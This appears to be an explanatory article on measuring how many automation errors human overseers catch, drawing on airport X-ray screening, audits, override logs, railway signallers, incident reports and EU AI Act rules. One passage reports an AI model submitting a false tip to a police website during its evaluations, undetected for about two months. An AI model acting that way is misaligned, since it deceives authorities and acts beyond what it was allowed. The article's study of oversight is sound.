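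Buser found that a screener's hit rate becomes reasonably consistent after about 100 planted threats, which means 5,000 bags if 2% of images contain one. Even then, a hit rate of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With enough data, the scores seem to reflect real ability. Buser compared them with the results of covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real threats through the checkpoint, and concluded that TIP can be a valid measure of how well screeners find such threats.

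Planting threats also makes them less rare, so the hit rate applies only while the planting continues.

Other organisations can copy the method if they make sure planted errors do no harm. A hospital that plants wrong medication lists, for example, needs software that reveals each one as soon as the pharmacist approves it, before a doctor can use it.

### Planted threats and automated alarms

Many airports also use software that marks possible explosives on the X-ray image. A planted bomb tests how screeners handle an automation error only if the software fails to mark it.

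*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) simulated this situation with 100 professional screeners. The bombs were inside electronic devices, which the screeners saw either separately in a tray or packed in a bag. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms on harmless images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported rates.

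| | Device in tray | Device in bag |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs that screeners cleared | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs found if staff search every marked bag | 85% | 80% |

The software alone marked 75% of the bombs, so the screeners missed more bombs by dismissing correct alarms than they found without an alarm. They had some reason to doubt the alarms, since only 12 of the 46 were correct. In an earlier simulation with 122 screeners, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found that compliance depended on the share of alarms that were correct.

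The last row assumes that a search finds every bomb in a marked bag and that screeners inspect the unmarked bags as before. Huegli and colleagues recommend this arrangement. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* also found that it detected more than letting screeners judge the alarms on screen, but produced slightly more false alarms.

The researchers blame over-reliance for the unmarked bombs that screeners missed. But a control group without the software was worse at finding bombs in trays than the group with it, so the control group must have missed at least nearly half of the bombs. The difficulty of the images could therefore explain much of the 60%.

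Among the 59 screeners who completed the questionnaire, trust ratings were not significantly correlated with following alarms (−.11) or with clearing images that had no alarm (.14). The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship.

Screeners caught far more of the software's misses when the bombs were easier to recognise. In a simulation reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), the software again marked 75% of the bombs, and screeners found 90–93% of all bombs, marked and unmarked. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones.

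This experiment also tested errors in which the software marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife somewhere else. Screeners missed more knives when the software made such errors, with a difference of about 8 points between conditions. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly and were about 3 on a seven-point scale in every group.

Prohibited items appeared in 12.5% of the images in the 2022 simulation and 24% in the 2025 simulation, far more often than at a checkpoint. To measure how often screeners catch bombs the software misses in daily operation, an airport could log whether the software marks each planted bomb, then calculate the screeners' hit rate separately for the unmarked ones.

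### Audits of accepted outputs

Unlike planted items, an *audit* can show how many of the automation's own errors get through. The organisation draws a random sample of the outputs that its reviewers accepted and has someone else recheck them. This auditor should not know what the reviewer decided, and should have more time or better evidence.

Suppose an auditor re-examines 500 of 10,000 accepted outputs and finds that 10 are wrong. The error rate among accepted outputs is then about 2% (95% confidence interval about 1.1% to 3.6%), so around 200 errors have probably got through.

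This isn't the miss rate, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers rejected. The catch rate needs both numbers:

catch rate = errors rejected / (errors rejected + errors accepted)

The same audit result is compatible with very different catch rates. The table assumes for simplicity that every output the reviewers rejected was wrong.

| Errors rejected | Errors accepted (estimate) | Reliability of the automation | Catch rate |
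|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 98% | 9% |
| 200 | 200 | 96% | 50% |
| 1,800 | 200 | 83% | 90% |

In the first row, few errors get through because the automation rarely makes any. The reviewers catch almost none of the errors it does make, so if the automation got worse, most of the new errors would reach customers or patients.

Reviewers also reject right outputs, so the auditor has to check a sample of rejections too. Suppose the reviewers rejected 300 outputs, 200 of them wrong and 100 right. The catch rate is 50%, and the false alarm rate is 100 out of roughly 9,900 right outputs, or about 1%. Given the uncertainty in the audit, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 65%. The auditor would need to check about 2,000 accepted outputs instead of 500 to halve the margin of error on the 2% estimate.

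Auditors also miss errors, and a second auditor can help estimate how many. Suppose both check the same 500 outputs independently. The first finds 10 errors, and the second finds 9, including 6 of the first auditor's 10, or 60%. If the second auditor's 9 errors are also 60% of the total, there are 15 errors. That would raise the estimated share of errors among accepted outputs to 3% and lower the estimated catch rate from 50% to 40%. The true number of errors is probably higher, because both auditors will tend to miss errors that are hard for everyone to see.

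### Logs of overrides and approvals

Most organisations already log how often people reject or change an automated output. Unlike an audit, analysing these logs takes almost no work, but the override rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate. A low rate of overrides can mean that the automation is good or that people approve almost everything.

An override rate can mislead because it doesn't show how many of the overrides were appropriate. For example, hospital software warns doctors when a prescription conflicts with something in the patient's record, such as an allergy. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) analysed about 157,000 of these alerts, of which prescribers overrode 53%. They overrode alerts about allergies and alerts about weak kidneys almost equally often, at 77% and 78%. But when the researchers reviewed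 a sample of the overrides, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, produce similar logs. In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the actions it asks permission to take. This rate doesn't show whether the actions users rejected were the agent's errors.

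Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), shows why one log is not enough. Experienced users let the agent run without asking permission in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The first difference alone could suggest growing complacency, but experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Neither measure shows whether they stopped the agent when it was actually making a mistake.

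A log can be more useful if it records how long each approval took. Someone who approves a 400-line code change after three seconds has almost certainly not read it. A long delay is harder to interpret, because the person may have been checking the code or doing something else. A log is most useful for helping to choose which approvals to audit, such as the very fast ones and a random sample of the rest.

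### Watching people at work

Observers can record what logs leave out, such as whether people look at the automation when they aren't operating it. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 British railway signallers who work with software that sets the routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. Signallers can block the software on a section of track or set a route before it does. A researcher sat with them for 24 sessions of 90 minutes and noted every five seconds what they were doing. On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% doing nothing related to signalling.

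The signallers also rated 19 statements about the software. Those who intervened least, compared with others at the same workstation, reported more trust in it and a better understanding of how it works. Trust was not clearly related to how much time the signallers spent monitoring.

The comparison of interventions involved only about 13 people. The researchers also tested each of 19 statements against three activities, so about three of the 57 results would be significant by chance. They found nine, which suggests a real relationship, but the statements overlap too much to count as separate evidence.

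The study does not show whether trust made signallers better or worse at catching errors. An intervention may have prevented a bad decision or replaced a good one, and the researchers did not record which. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that their method documents what happened but not why. One signaller intervened much more on one day than on another, although the workstation was reportedly running smoothly on both.

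These interventions are hard to judge even afterwards, because the software doesn't show in advance which route it will select. A railway could simulate the same traffic without a given intervention and compare the delays. An intervention that reduced delays would count as a correction, and one that increased them would count as the signaller's own error.

### Incident reports

Incident reports contain only errors that someone eventually noticed. They can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant in a test, but they don't provide a catch rate. According to CSET, US road safety investigators examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, and foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. The crash reports can't show how often drivers corrected the system in time to prevent a crash.

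An automation error can also go undetected when people attribute its effects to something else. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. People believed the system despite substantial evidence against it, so they mistook its errors for theft.

A detailed investigation can show which stage of error management failed. CSET compares two American air defence systems. In 2003, Patriot missile operators were involved in three friendly fire incidents, two of which hit coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of these incidents, a person had confirmed the attack on a target the system had misidentified. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Their AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending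 military one, so teaching them to distrust the system would not have helped.

Incident reports are also a source for time to detection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes cases in which its AI model Claude acted on real websites. In one case from July, which Fortune also covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little harm, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

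Detection and reporting are separate steps, and the two months cover both. An organisation that finds an error after a day but takes eight weeks to decide whom to tell has a different problem from one that takes eight weeks to notice it. An incident log should therefore record when the error happened, when someone noticed it, when the people affected were told and when the damage was repaired.

Average detection times from such a log will usually be too short because the errors that take longest to find are not yet in it. If a company reviews in October everything that has gone wrong since July, no incident on its list can have taken much more than three months to find, and errors that take a year to surface will be missing. When a company discovers one kind of error, it can search old records for others like it and may find some that nobody had reported.

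### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect malfunctions, override outputs, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

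Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate and sets no minimum for it. Article 15 requires suppliers to state how accurate the system is, but that doesn't show how many of its errors people catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* questions whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough, and proposes that technical standards draw on research about the bias.

The Act also requires suppliers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident can still meet the deadline.

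According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, EU regulation requires security screeners at many airports to reach a minimum hit rate on threat image projection (TIP). Screeners who fall short need extra training and must pass an image test before they can screen bags again. This rule covers threats in baggage rather than automation errors, but regulators could set a similar minimum for the share of errors that people catch when reviewing AI output. They would also have to limit how many correct outputs a reviewer may reject.
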